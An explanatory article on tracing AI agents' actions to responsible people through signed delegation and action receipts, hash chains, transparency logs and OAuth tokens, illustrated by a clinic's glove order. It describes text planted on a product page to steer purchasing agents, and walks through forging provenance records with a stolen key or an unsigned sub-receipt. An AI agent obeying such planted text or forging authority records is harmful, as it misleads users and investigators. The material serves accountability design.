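# Tracing the actions of AI agents to the people behind them: signed receipts and audit trails

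## The people, programs and records involved

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts through tools, accounts or other software. People use agents to buy goods, write and deploy code and publish text, and an agent often passes part of its job to an agent run by another firm. Attribution means establishing which agent took a given action, under whose authority and for whose benefit. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, so attribution must identify a person or a company. Researchers and small firms have proposed supporting it with signed records, which software would create when someone grants permission or an agent acts.

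### An order for gloves

A buyer at a clinic tells her assistant agent to order examination gloves and spend at most $500. The clinic rents the assistant from a software company. The assistant has no account with any glove supplier, so it hands the job to a second firm's purchasing agent, which orders 40 boxes for $480 through a supplier's ordering service.

The buyer is the user, the person who gives an agent its task and authority (many papers say "principal" or "owner"). An operator is the firm or person that runs an agent and controls its software. This order involves two operators, the software company and the purchasing firm. The supplier's ordering system is the receiving service, the outside system on which an agent acts. The delegation chain is the series of hand-overs from the buyer to the assistant, then to the purchasing agent, and then to the order.

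The remaining role is the beneficiary, the person who gains from the action. Normally this is the clinic, which gets its gloves. But suppose the same gloves cost $390 elsewhere, and the supplier's owner had planted text on the product page to steer purchasing agents towards it. The buyer authorised the order and the purchasing firm operated the agent that placed it, but the supplier's owner gained a $480 sale that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Accurate records of who gave permission and whose software ran would lead an investigator to the buyer and the purchasing firm, but not to the supplier's owner.

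Even on the clinic's side there may be several people to ask. Chan and colleagues observe that the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them could each bear some responsibility. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a receiving service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. None of those checks covers who gains from the agent's actions, which seems fine for a shop deciding whether to accept an order but much less so for somebody trying to work out afterwards why the order was placed.

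### What an ordinary system writes down

Nobody in the example has installed anything special, and the order leaves plenty of records anyway.

| Step | Record it would usually leave | Who could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer gives the instruction | Chat history and the assistant's activity log | The software company; the buyer too, if the product lets her delete chats |
| The assistant hands over the job | One entry in the software company's log, another in the purchasing firm's | Each firm, in its own log |
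| The purchasing agent compares suppliers | Log of the model's output and the tools it called | The purchasing firm |
| The purchasing agent places the order | Order entry with account name, time and internet address | The supplier |
| The purchasing firm pays | Bank or card statement | The bank |
| The gloves arrive | Delivery note | The carrier and the clinic's storeroom |

Except for the bank and the carrier, everyone in the right-hand column has a stake in the outcome of a dispute over this order. The supplier never sees the $500 limit, which is in the chat history and perhaps in the hand-over, if the assistant passed it on. South and colleagues see this problem in current practice generally: a user can write a budget into the prompt, or an operator can block certain actions, but the receiving service gets no information about either restriction. They would prefer that the agent have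 authority to buy from specific services, with the card details in secure storage and an explicit spending limit enforced by software.

The supplier probably accepted the order because the purchasing agent presented an access token, a string of characters that lets a program do certain things in someone's account without the password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), which describes the most common token system, gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She enters her password only at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues a token to the printing service.

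Such a token helps somewhat with attribution, because the supplier can tell that the order came through the purchasing firm's account. But Chan and colleagues note that a token belongs to one service, so it cannot link an agent's activity across different services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. The supplier's system has no record connecting the order to the assistant or the buyer. Internet addresses are even weaker evidence, since they change and several users can share one.

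### Hashes, keys and signatures

Signed records rely on a few cryptographic tools that are much older than AI agents. The simplest is the hash function, which turns a file of almost any length into a short string of fixed length called a digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several hash functions. One of them, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest, which people usually write as 64 characters. Anyone who hashes "gloves, at most $500" with SHA-256 gets the same digest, but changing the limit to $5,000 will almost certainly produce a different one. Nobody can feasibly find a text that matches a given digest, or two texts that share one, so someone who records an instruction's digest can later check whether the instruction has changed.

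Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a digest doesn't show who wrote the text. To show that, the writer needs a pair of mathematically related numbers called keys. She keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Her software combines the private key with the digest to make a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three digital signature methods. One of them, RSA, can be worked out by hand with small numbers. Let the buyer's public key be the pair (33, 3), her private key the pair (33, 7), and the digest of her instruction 4.

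- To sign, her software computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. The signature is 16.
- To check it, the supplier computes 16³ = 4,096 and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 4. That matches the digest, so the signature is valid.

Had someone altered the instruction so that its digest became 5, the check would still have produced 4, and the mismatch would have exposed the change. A key this small is useless in practice, since anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the private key from there. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer. (A large quantum computer would be another matter. NIST does not expect any of the three methods to withstand one, which is awkward for records that people mean to keep for decades.)

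A valid signature proves only that a holder of the private key signed those exact bytes.

A statement with a valid signature may still be false. If the purchasing firm signs a statement that its agent found no cheaper supplier, the signature is valid whether or not the agent looked. A valid signature also doesn't identify who holds the key. NIST gives the example of a person who signs a message with any working key pair and passes it off as the US President's. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that sends treatment details to an insurer's agent, and a third agent that poses as the hospital to submit fraudulent claims. The impostor could sign every claim validly with its own key.

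The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted certification authority that a public key belongs to a particular owner. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for the broader task of authenticating someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They stress that the identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when, say, a court case requires it.

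Certificates also have weaknesses. NIST warns that if an authority fails to check that an applicant has the private key, a dishonest applicant might attach his name to a key that someone else uses and claim that person's signed messages as his own. A trusted party that generates a key pair for someone else also knows the private key, so everyone has to trust it not to pose as the owner. The software company will probably manage the private key for the buyer of the gloves. A signature in her name would then show that the company's computers signed, but we would need some further reason to believe that she had asked them to.

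### Chains, trees and public logs

A signature protects only one record, so to protect a sequence, software can build a hash chain, in which each record contains the digest of the one before. For example, record 1 might hold the $500 permission, record 2 the hand-over and the digest of record 1, and record 3 the order and the digest of record 2. If somebody later changes $500 to $5,000 in record 1, that record's digest will no longer match the copy in record 2.

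A firm that keeps the only copy of the chain can rewrite record 1 and recompute everything after it. It can also cut off the last record, and the shorter chain will look fine. The chain becomes useful once an outsider has noted the latest digest. Even then, it cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so proving completeness (that no relevant record is missing) takes different evidence from proving that each record is genuine.

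To check one record in a long chain, an outsider may have to work through a great many others. A Merkle tree cuts this work down by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of digests, and so on up to a single digest at the top, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through a tree with seven records. With simpler labels it has this shape, where H4 is the digest of record 4 and H34 is the digest of H3 and H4 together:

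```
                root
              /      \
         H1234        H567
         /   \        /   \
      H12    H34    H56    H7
      / \    / \    / \
    H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

Suppose the clinic's permission is record 4 and an auditor already knows the root. To prove that the record is in the tree, the keeper of the list gives her the record and three digests: H3, H12 and H567. She hashes the record to get H4, combines it with H3 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H567. If the result equals the root, the record is in the tree. For a million records, she would need at most 20 digests. The tree also lets her check that earlier records haven't changed. When the list had four records, its root was H1234. If she noted that root then, she now needs only H567 to confirm that the new root contains the same four records.

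A transparency log is a public list built on such a tree. Its keeper can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for website certificates, because certification authorities sometimes issue a certificate to the wrong party. The log gives each submitter a signed timestamp. It does not stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but website owners can watch the new entries for certificates they never requested.

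The design would work for any kind of data, so a clinic could in principle monitor a log of agents' permissions for any issued in its name that it never gave. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show the clinic one version of the log and the supplier another. Their protocol does not solve this, so people who rely on a log still have to trust whoever runs it.

### Delegation receipts and action receipts

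A delegation receipt is a signed record, made before an action, of what one party allowed another to do. The buyer's receipt would read something like "this assistant may order gloves for at most $500, until Friday". The assistant would need another delegation receipt for the purchasing agent, with the same limit or a lower one. An action receipt is a signed record that a particular action was attempted and how it ended, for example "40 boxes, $480, accepted at 10:14".

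A delegation receipt can exist without an action receipt, and vice versa. If the purchasing agent crashed before it reached the supplier, the delegation receipts would be valid even though no gloves had been ordered. If the agent ordered $480 worth of printer toner, the supplier could hold a genuine action receipt for an order nobody had permitted. To link the two receipts, the action receipt can include the digest of the permission it relies on. An audit trail is the ordered collection of such records, which a reader can later use to reconstruct what happened. The beneficiary appears in it only if someone adds a line naming him, and that line is a claim by whoever signed it.

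### The standing of an Internet-Draft

Many of the proposed receipt formats exist as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents in the public collection of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can write one. According to the IETF's guidance, *Internet-Drafts*, a draft has no formal status and its opinions are the authors' alone. It can gain standing if, for example, an IETF working group adopts it or the IETF approves it for the RFC ("Request for Comments") series, in which finished specifications appear.

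RFCs also differ in status. Hardt's *OAuth 2.0* (2012), the predecessor of the 2021 draft with the printing service, is on the path towards a full standard, while the certificate log RFC by Laurie and colleagues is labelled "Experimental". *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), an Internet-Draft that rewrites the IETF's rules, reserves the title of Internet Standard for specifications with significant implementation and successful operational experience. The entry level, Proposed Standard, usually requires neither, so a receipt format could reach that level before anyone had used it in practice.

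Under the same rules, a draft left unchanged for more than six months is marked "Expired". Carpenter (2026) argues in *Some Anachronisms in IETF Standards Process Documents* that the expiry is meaningless, because old drafts stay in the public archive and authors often feel obliged to re-post theirs every six months with no significant change. A recent date on a draft is therefore weak evidence that anyone is still working on it.

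## Why tracing an action to a person takes signed records

The argument for signed records has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only people and firms can pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison.
2. Whoever runs an agent can copy, rename or delete it.
3. Each hand-over between agents can lose or change the user's instruction.
4. The party whose conduct is in question usually writes the log.
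5. Therefore, an outsider who wants to know who was behind an action needs records that this party could not have altered.

The premises are mostly right, though the evidence for the third is thin and the conclusion needs a small correction.

### Testing the premises

A penalty on an AI agent works only if some person or firm loses something as a result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes markets in which agents bid for one another's tasks, and an agent that performs badly loses reputation, permissions or a deposit. But the deposit is somebody's money, and a bad reputation matters to the owner only if they can't start again with a new agent. The paper lists the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, among the threats to such a market.

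Copying an agent makes its actions harder to trace, even when nobody is cheating. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, describes an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, which could be counted as one agent or as eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. The difference matters because two copies may work for different people, and anyone who confuses them will blame the wrong person. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish the "agent instance", one running copy with a particular user, history and set of tools. Account names are a poor way to identify an instance. Tang and Saadé point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026) that an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, manage other agents and act for several people.

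The third premise is supported by a good argument but not much data. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current AI models have a wide one, because a model complies with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and that small misunderstandings therefore pass quickly down a chain. They don't measure how often this happens, but it could happen if, for example, "examination gloves" became "gloves" at the first hand-over and the clinic received gardening gloves.

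South and colleagues suggest that the second agent send back a precise version of the instruction as it understood it, for the user or the first agent to approve. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data, and the accounting agent's reply specifies read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Someone reading the exchange later could then see at which hand-over the instruction changed.

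The fourth premise held for most of the glove order, where only the bank and the carrier had no stake in a dispute. Tang and Saadé list what an investigator needs to know: who authorised the agent, where it ran, how anyone configured or modified it, and which policies governed it. Most of that sits with the operator. Without it, they write, attribution becomes "speculative". (Theirs is a Microsoft-funded white paper that draws on interviews and workshops, so this is expert opinion.)

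Long chains make the problem worse. The software company may have a contract with the purchasing firm but none with that firm's subcontractors, and the purchasing firm may prefer not to name them. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each firm's agent check the next agent's work and pass a signed report back up the chain. The software company then has to trust the purchasing firm's account of its subcontractor.

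The premises support keeping records that no single interested party can alter, but they don't strictly require signatures. A neutral firm could hold a copy of every log, and for some trades that may be simpler. Signatures are convenient when the parties share no record-keeper, because nobody has to trust whoever keeps the file. If the purchasing firm holds a $500 permission that the clinic signed, the firm can't change it to $5,000, and the clinic will struggle to claim that it never gave permission.

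### From an action to a legal identity

South and colleagues use the term "authenticated delegation" for delegation that lets the receiving service check that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that it has permission to do so. The permission must be cryptographically linked to that person's digital identity, which could be a government-grade credential or just an email account. An email account is rather weak for tracing someone who doesn't want to be found.

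This information is useful for more than assigning blame. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The agent cannot process video, so it produces a diagnosis from the text records alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have flagged the video for a human to review.

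The identity binding proposed by Chan and colleagues would link an agent to a human or a corporation, much as a car's licence plate leads through a registry to a driver. Ordinary logins, by contrast, often lead only to a pseudonymous internet user. An agent's internet phone calls could carry the identity of the person who controls it, which would help against scams. Identity binding could also provide evidence that an agent entered a contract for a particular person.

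The paper leaves open how finely to trace actions. According to the paper, linking every mouse click to an identity is probably infeasible, and it may be better to link groups of actions.

### Guessing the person from behaviour

Without signed records, an investigator could try to work backwards from what an agent writes and when it acts. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) examined whether an observer could tell if an agent on Moltbook had produced a given post on its own or on a person's instructions. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people are supposed to take part only through agents they configure. The researchers collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the platform's first 12 days, about half of everything on it.

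Their answer is no, based on an argument rather than the data. Let z be 0 if the agent produced the post on its own and 1 if a person directed it. The observer sees only X, which consists of the post's text, time, community, votes and replies. For any post with z = 0, a person could instead have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that style, at about that time, and X would have been the same. Because both values of z fit the same X, the observer cannot tell from X which is true.

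Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture. They could not have checked it against their dataset, because the agents' instructions were private and nobody knew the true z for any post. The argument also shows only that an observer can never be certain, not that she can do no better than chance. For example, if people rarely dictate dull posts, she can guess that a dull post is probably the agent's own.

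The study allows for some partial evidence. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could type an instruction, the response is more likely to be autonomous, though somebody may have told the agent weeks earlier to comment on any such event. A search for text patterns also flagged 26.8% of posts as disclosing private information, such as credentials, locations or the identity of the person behind the agent. The absence of such information in a post proves nothing about who was behind it.

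Groups of agents are easier to tell apart than single posts. The researchers scored agents on five signals, including reputation, a verified email address and a link to an owner's outside account, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The high scorers took part in twice as many communities (2.31 against 1.15) and received 1.6 times as many upvotes. This comparison may be useful for filtering data, but it doesn't show which group had more human direction.

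*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to infer whether a person intervened. Moltbook agents wake on a regular cycle, but a person can prompt one at any moment, so irregular gaps between posts suggest human intervention. The paper measures irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Four gaps of 4 hours give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.2, which gives a coefficient of 1.3. The paper treats values above 1 as characteristic of human intervention.

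This method doesn't contradict the conjecture, because it uses an agent's whole history rather than a single post. It is also easy to evade, because a person can leave an instruction for the agent to act on the next time it is scheduled to run. Tang and Saadé expect attackers in general to evade tracing, and they could do so by planting false clues or mimicking the behaviour of legitimate agents.

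The Moltbook results have further limitations. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover 12 days on one platform and may not apply to places where people and agents mix. They also assume that every account is an agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another Moltbook study, found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which looks automated, but its researchers did not verify that all accounts were non-human.

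Evidence that a person directed a post does not necessarily show who that person was. On Moltbook, behaviour did little to identify the person. Every agent profile in the dataset carried owner data, and the platform verified agents through accounts on X, so the lead to a person came from a registration record, though an X account may be pseudonymous. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that platforms could partly resolve whether a person directed a post by disclosing agents' instructions, which would also mean relying on a record.

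### Objections to tracing

If the software company that operates the assistant must pay for whatever the assistant sets in motion, the clinic hardly needs a delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose something close to this. In their framework, if A delegates work to B and B passes it to C, A holds B liable, and B then seeks the money from C. They also suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. If the agent accepts liability, its operator would presumably have to pay. Some experts Tang and Saadé consulted also favoured allocating responsibility in advance, by analogy with manufacturers' strict liability for certain defects.

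This would work well for the gloves, because the clinic knows the software company and has a contract with it. But a stranger whom an agent has defrauded by phone must first find out whose agent called. *How to Count AIs* makes the same point, that the person in charge must be identified before they can be held liable. If a user told the operator's agent to commit the fraud, the operator will also want proof of her instruction before it pays for her crime.

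So the objection is partly right. Strangers need a way to find one responsible firm, and each firm needs good records of its dealings with its immediate neighbours in the chain, but perhaps nobody needs to see all of it.

**Universal tracing would end anonymity.** Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of exposure could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and suppress new ideas. They propose that a trusted intermediary keep identities confidential, much as internet providers do with customers' details unless a criminal investigation requires them. A service might learn only that a real person is responsible.

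Sealing the identity reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because intruders can break into the intermediary and a whistleblower may not trust its promise. South and colleagues see a related problem in their own design, where the company that confirms users' identities could follow those users' agents from one service to another. Separate pseudonyms for each service would help but add complexity. Chan and colleagues concede that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. That seems right, since a payment agent and an agent that posts political opinions don't need the same rule.

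**The person named on the record may not have been in control.** *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. The term "moral crumple zone" describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone, according to the ethnography site EPIC, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

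Signed records could make this worse. Suppose the buyer at the clinic approves forty requests a day, each showing a product name, a price and a button. Her signature is on the order for overpriced gloves, although she never saw the price comparison. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without reviewing them properly. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

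Dropping the records wouldn't protect her, since the software company could still point to her account. It would help more to record what she could control: what the screen showed her, what alternatives she had, and who chose the settings. Tomašev and colleagues would also have the software require more of her attention when a decision is uncertain or important, and less otherwise. It's unclear whether any of this would change whom people blame, because Elish's cases concern public judgement as well as evidence.

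Tomašev and colleagues say that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks may not justify the effort of negotiating, checking and contracting. They suggest cheap service for routine work and high assurance for critical work, with mandatory checks for things like financial transactions and health data, so that competition on price doesn't reduce safety. The high-assurance techniques they have in mind are mathematical proofs of correct computation and votes among several agents. An ordinary signature takes much less work than these, and the inconvenience is more likely to come from setting up identities and, as South and colleagues note, from repeated sign-ins.

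A threshold applied to each action separately can also miss fraud made up of many small actions. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Each stream on its own was low-stakes, so a tracing rule that exempted small actions would exempt the whole fraud. A sensible threshold would have to count the total across accounts, which requires some way to tell that the accounts belong together.

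### Who gained

Records of authority do not identify who benefits from an action, because they cover who permitted what and are usually made beforehand, whereas gains depend on what happens afterwards. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose refers to the user, the agent and the limits of the permission, but has no dedicated field for who will profit. Adding one would not help much. In the glove example, the buyer would have honestly entered "the clinic", because she did not know what the supplier's owner had planted on his page.

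To find him, an investigator would need evidence of other kinds:

- **Payment records** would show that $480 went to the supplier's account. Banks already have to check who their customers are.
- **Ownership records** would connect the supplier to its owner, if the register is accurate and he hasn't put the company in someone else's name.
- **A saved copy of the product page**, as the purchasing agent saw it, would contain the planted text. Evidence of who edited the page would still be necessary to pin it on him.

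Signed records can make this search easier. An action receipt that includes the payee's account number gives the investigator a place to start, and a signed permission helps her rule out that the buyer asked for this supplier. In the Spotify case, by contrast, a valid permission for every fake account would have shown little more than many apparent listeners. Following the money was more useful, because the scheme was pointless unless the royalties reached the man who ran it.

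Some gains leave no such trail. Tomašev and colleagues describe a client who gives a competitor's agent genuine tasks, then falsely reports that the agent failed, to drive it out of the market. No money passes from the victim to the saboteur, who benefits later, when the victim's customers go elsewhere.

Most people who gain from an action have done nothing wrong. The glove manufacturer profited from the order too, as did the purchasing firm if it charged a commission. An investigator could find all of them through the payment records, but she would need the product page and its editing history to work out which one had interfered.

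## How permission is signed and passed from agent to agent

The buyer at the clinic could give her agent the password to her account with a glove supplier. The supplier's system would then treat the agent as the buyer and record its orders as hers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a technical standard, uses the term "impersonation" when the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the person. Impersonation need not be reckless, because the agent's access can be limited to certain actions or to an hour. But it hinders attribution because an order by the buyer and an order by her agent leave the same record.

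Under "delegation", by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity and presents a token that names both parties. For the glove order, the relevant part of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "buyer@clinic.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "sub" (subject) is the person for whom all the agents are acting. The "act" (actor) entry identifies the agent acting now, and an "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier one. To get this token, the purchasing agent would send an authorisation server the token it received from the assistant. The server would check that token and issue a new one with the purchasing agent added.

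The list is only as reliable as that server, because neither the buyer nor the assistant has to sign it. The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", so the supplier must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access, though an investigator can still read them afterwards. The exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, so the purchasing agent's token may keep working after the software company cancels the assistant's. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether to pass the cancellation on.

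McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications, including the one that defines "act", give no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, would add a signed receipt for each hand-over, recording which issuer added which actor. Both are Internet-Drafts from April 2026.

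### A receipt signed with the user's own key

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, objects that in existing systems the operator controls the evidence of what the user approved. Nelson proposes a delegation receipt that can be signed only with the user's private key. The proposal is an Internet-Draft by one author, at a firm called Authproof. Version 10, dated 13 June 2026, expires on 15 December unless a newer version replaces it.

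The receipt is a short structured file. For the gloves, its main fields could contain the following.

| Field | What it holds | The buyer's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| `scope` | Permitted and forbidden actions, each written as an operation and a resource | Permitted: read glove-catalogues, write glove-orders, delegate glove-orders |
| `boundaries` | Prohibitions that the operator may not override | `deny:write:recurring-orders` |
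| `timeWindow` | When the permission starts and ends | Monday 09:00 to Friday 17:00 |
| `operatorInstructionsHash` | Digest of the instructions the operator will give the agent | Digest of the software company's instructions to the assistant |
| `publicKey` | The user's public key | The buyer's public key |
| `signature` | The user's signature over the rest of the receipt | The buyer's signature |

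Anything the scope doesn't list is forbidden. Nelson also bans ordinary language from the scope, because software cannot reliably decide whether a given action counts as "manage email".

The software company shows the buyer its instructions and the proposed limits, and she reviews and signs them. Her software then sends the receipt to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and a proof that the receipt is in the log. The assistant may start work only after the log returns both. The timestamp comes from an outside timestamp authority, not the software company's clock, so the company can't write a permission after a bad order and backdate it.

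Before each action, the agent must run up to 15 checks. These include checking that nobody has revoked the receipt, the signature is valid, the time window is open, and the action is within the scope and not prohibited. Another check hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the digest in the receipt. If the software company had added "prefer suppliers that pay us commission" after the buyer signed, the digests would differ and the agent would have to stop.

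That check works only if the checking software sees the instructions the agent actually receives. The operator may well run both the checker and the agent, and a dishonest operator could show the checker the old text and give the agent the new one. Nelson recognises a related problem, that a compromised system could pass the checks and then ignore the scope, and proposes to address it with hardware that measures the software it is running and controls deep in the operating system. The prototype so far only simulates the hardware. In version 3, from April, Nelson claimed that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". By June, Nelson claimed only that it reduces reliance on the operator, which seems about right.

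The buyer could put the $500 limit in the optional "constraints" entry that each permitted action can carry, since the receipt has no dedicated field for it. Her signature would cover the limit, so it would be good evidence in a later dispute. But none of the 15 checks compares a price with a limit, so the agent's software would let a $5,000 order through unless somebody wrote an extra check.

A bigger gap for attribution is that none of the required fields identifies the operator or the agent. The receipt shows only that the holder of a particular key allowed glove orders under certain instructions. An investigator would have to rely on the text of those instructions, or on an optional field for extra information, to find out whose agent was supposed to follow them. She would also need an outside source to find out whose key it is, since the public key that verifies the signature comes from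 the receipt itself.

The draft has flaws that wider use would presumably expose. Its sample receipt permits an agent to write to a calendar but also includes "deny:write:*", which the draft elsewhere defines as a ban on all writing. Nelson seems to intend an exception for resources listed in the scope, but the check doesn't include one, so it would refuse the calendar entry. Authproof describes its prototype as "alpha" and reports that it passes 1,305 tests. These are the firm's own tests and don't show that anyone relies on the receipts.

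### Passing on less than you received

When the assistant hands the job to the purchasing agent, it issues a sub-receipt that contains the identifier of the buyer's receipt, called the parent. The buyer does not sign again, because she has already authorised the assistant and it may only pass on a narrower permission. The sub-receipt must allow only actions within the parent's scope, forbid everything the parent forbids, and have a time window that fits inside the parent's.

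Narrower here means strictly narrower. A sub-receipt that permits exactly the same actions as its parent fails the check. If the buyer had permitted only "write glove-orders", the assistant would have had nothing it could pass on. This is why her receipt in the table also permits delegation, one of the operation types in the draft. The assistant can drop "delegate" and pass on the other two:

```
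Buyer's receipt:   read catalogues, write orders, delegate orders
Sub-receipt:       read catalogues, write orders
```

The purchasing agent could then place the order but not hand it to a subcontractor, provided the software treats a missing "delegate" as a ban. By default, agents can pass permission along a chain at most three times before a user has to sign again.

Suppose the buyer changes her mind on Wednesday. She signs a revocation, and her software adds it to the same log. If she chooses to have the revocation cascade, the software also revokes every sub-receipt below hers. Otherwise, only the named receipt becomes invalid and the purchasing agent's sub-receipt stays valid, which may be what she wants if she is replacing the assistant but still needs the gloves.

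Revocation also takes time to reach checkers. Nelson recommends that they read the revocation log every 60 seconds, so an order could still be accepted in the minute after she cancels. The timestamps would at least show that the order came after the cancellation. If the revocation arrives while an order is in progress, the software must abort the order, but it may finish something harmless like reading a catalogue. A checker working offline skips the revocation check unless the receipt forbids offline use.

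The weakest part of the hand-over is the assistant's signature, which ties the assistant's key to a particular parent receipt and sub-receipt. The draft makes this signature optional, and the software checks it only when it is present. A stranger could therefore copy the identifier of the clinic's receipt from the log, write a sub-receipt within that receipt's limits, sign it with his own key and leave out the assistant's signature, and the checks as written would accept it. Making the signature compulsory wouldn't quite fix this, because the software verifies it against the public key in the parent receipt. The draft defines that key as the user's, so a genuine signature made with the assistant's own key would fail on the first hand-over.

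### False parents

Simpler designs have the same weakness, which Liu and Yu (2026) examine in detail in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They ask what a later reader needs to establish that one firm handed a job to another. In their setting, each firm holds its own signing key, and its software (not the AI model) signs a record for each step. The firm that hands over the job is the parent, here the software company, and the firm that takes it is the child, here the purchasing firm.

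They compare three ways to connect the records:

- In a signed linked list, the child's record contains the digest of the parent's record, and the child signs it.
- In a Merkle variant, the child's record contains the root of a Merkle tree over the chain so far, and again only the child signs.
- In a co-signed chain, both firms sign each hand-over. Liu and Yu call it a co-signed DAG, for directed acyclic graph, a set of one-way links that never loop back.

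Suppose a thief steals the purchasing firm's private key and wants to order printer toner and make it look as though the software company sent the job. With a linked list, he would do this as follows.

1. He gets hold of a record the software company has signed, such as its record for the glove order. The design does not depend on keeping such records secret.
2. He hashes it. Say the digest begins 7f3a.
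3. He writes a new record, "purchasing firm, toner, $480, parent 7f3a", and signs it with the stolen key.

A checker uses the purchasing firm's public key to confirm that the signature is valid. It then hashes the software company's record and gets 7f3a, which matches, so it accepts the chain. An investigator who follows the chain arrives at the software company and perhaps the clinic, neither of which had anything to do with the toner.

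The only difference in the Merkle variant is that he has to compute a new root. He has copies of the earlier records, so he can calculate it and sign it. A Merkle tree is useful for proving that one record belongs to a long list, but it doesn't require anyone else to agree to the new record.

In the co-signed chain, both firms must sign the same text. If A is the software company's record, B is the new record without the signatures on the hand-over, and H is the hash function, that text is

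τ = (label, H(A), B)

where the label only stops anyone from reusing the signature in some other protocol. The checker demands a signature on τ from each firm. The thief can produce the purchasing firm's. He might try to reuse the software company's signature from the glove order, but that signature covers a B that describes gloves. Changing B to toner changes τ, and the old signature no longer fits. Without the software company's private key he is stuck.

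Liu and Yu state this as a theorem about a game. The attacker holds the child's key, may collect genuine signatures on genuine hand-overs, and wins if the checker accepts a hand-over between the two firms that the parent never signed. The attacker wins with probability 1 against the linked list and the Merkle variant. Against the co-signed chain the probability is negligible, assuming that nobody can forge the signatures or find two texts with the same digest. The proof is short. Any hand-over that the checker accepts in this chain contains the parent's signature on exactly that text, so if the parent didn't sign it, the attacker must have forged the signature.

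That is not a deep result, and Liu and Yu say the cryptographic parts are standard. It is still useful, because a hash chain proves only that the child knew about the parent's record, even though it looks like proof of where the job came from.

Their analysis also covers thefts that co-signing does not stop.

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed chain |
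|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Name a parent that never handed over the job | Accepted | Rejected |
| The parent's | Change the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One firm's | Rewrite a run of later records that are all that firm's own | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both firms' | Invent a hand-over between them | Accepted | Accepted |

Two dishonest firms could invent a hand-over together, just as a thief with both keys could. The checker also relies on a list of approved firms and their public keys. If anyone could join that list, an attacker could enrol a firm of his own instead of stealing keys. Co-signing would show that the software company sent the job, but showing that the buyer had asked for it would require something like her delegation receipt.

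Co-signing also requires the parent to be online when the child takes the job. If the parent refuses or doesn't answer in time, the hand-over fails. Liu and Yu suggest the linked list for work that stays inside one firm, where there is no second party to ask.

### Altered chains and a live test

Liu and Yu generated 27,000 altered chains to test their software's checkers, which rejected all of them. The alterations included inserting a record with no genuine parent, removing a middle record and joining the records on either side, moving a record from one chain to another, and changing an early record after later ones had referred to it. In some tests they also gave a parent more children than its limit allowed.

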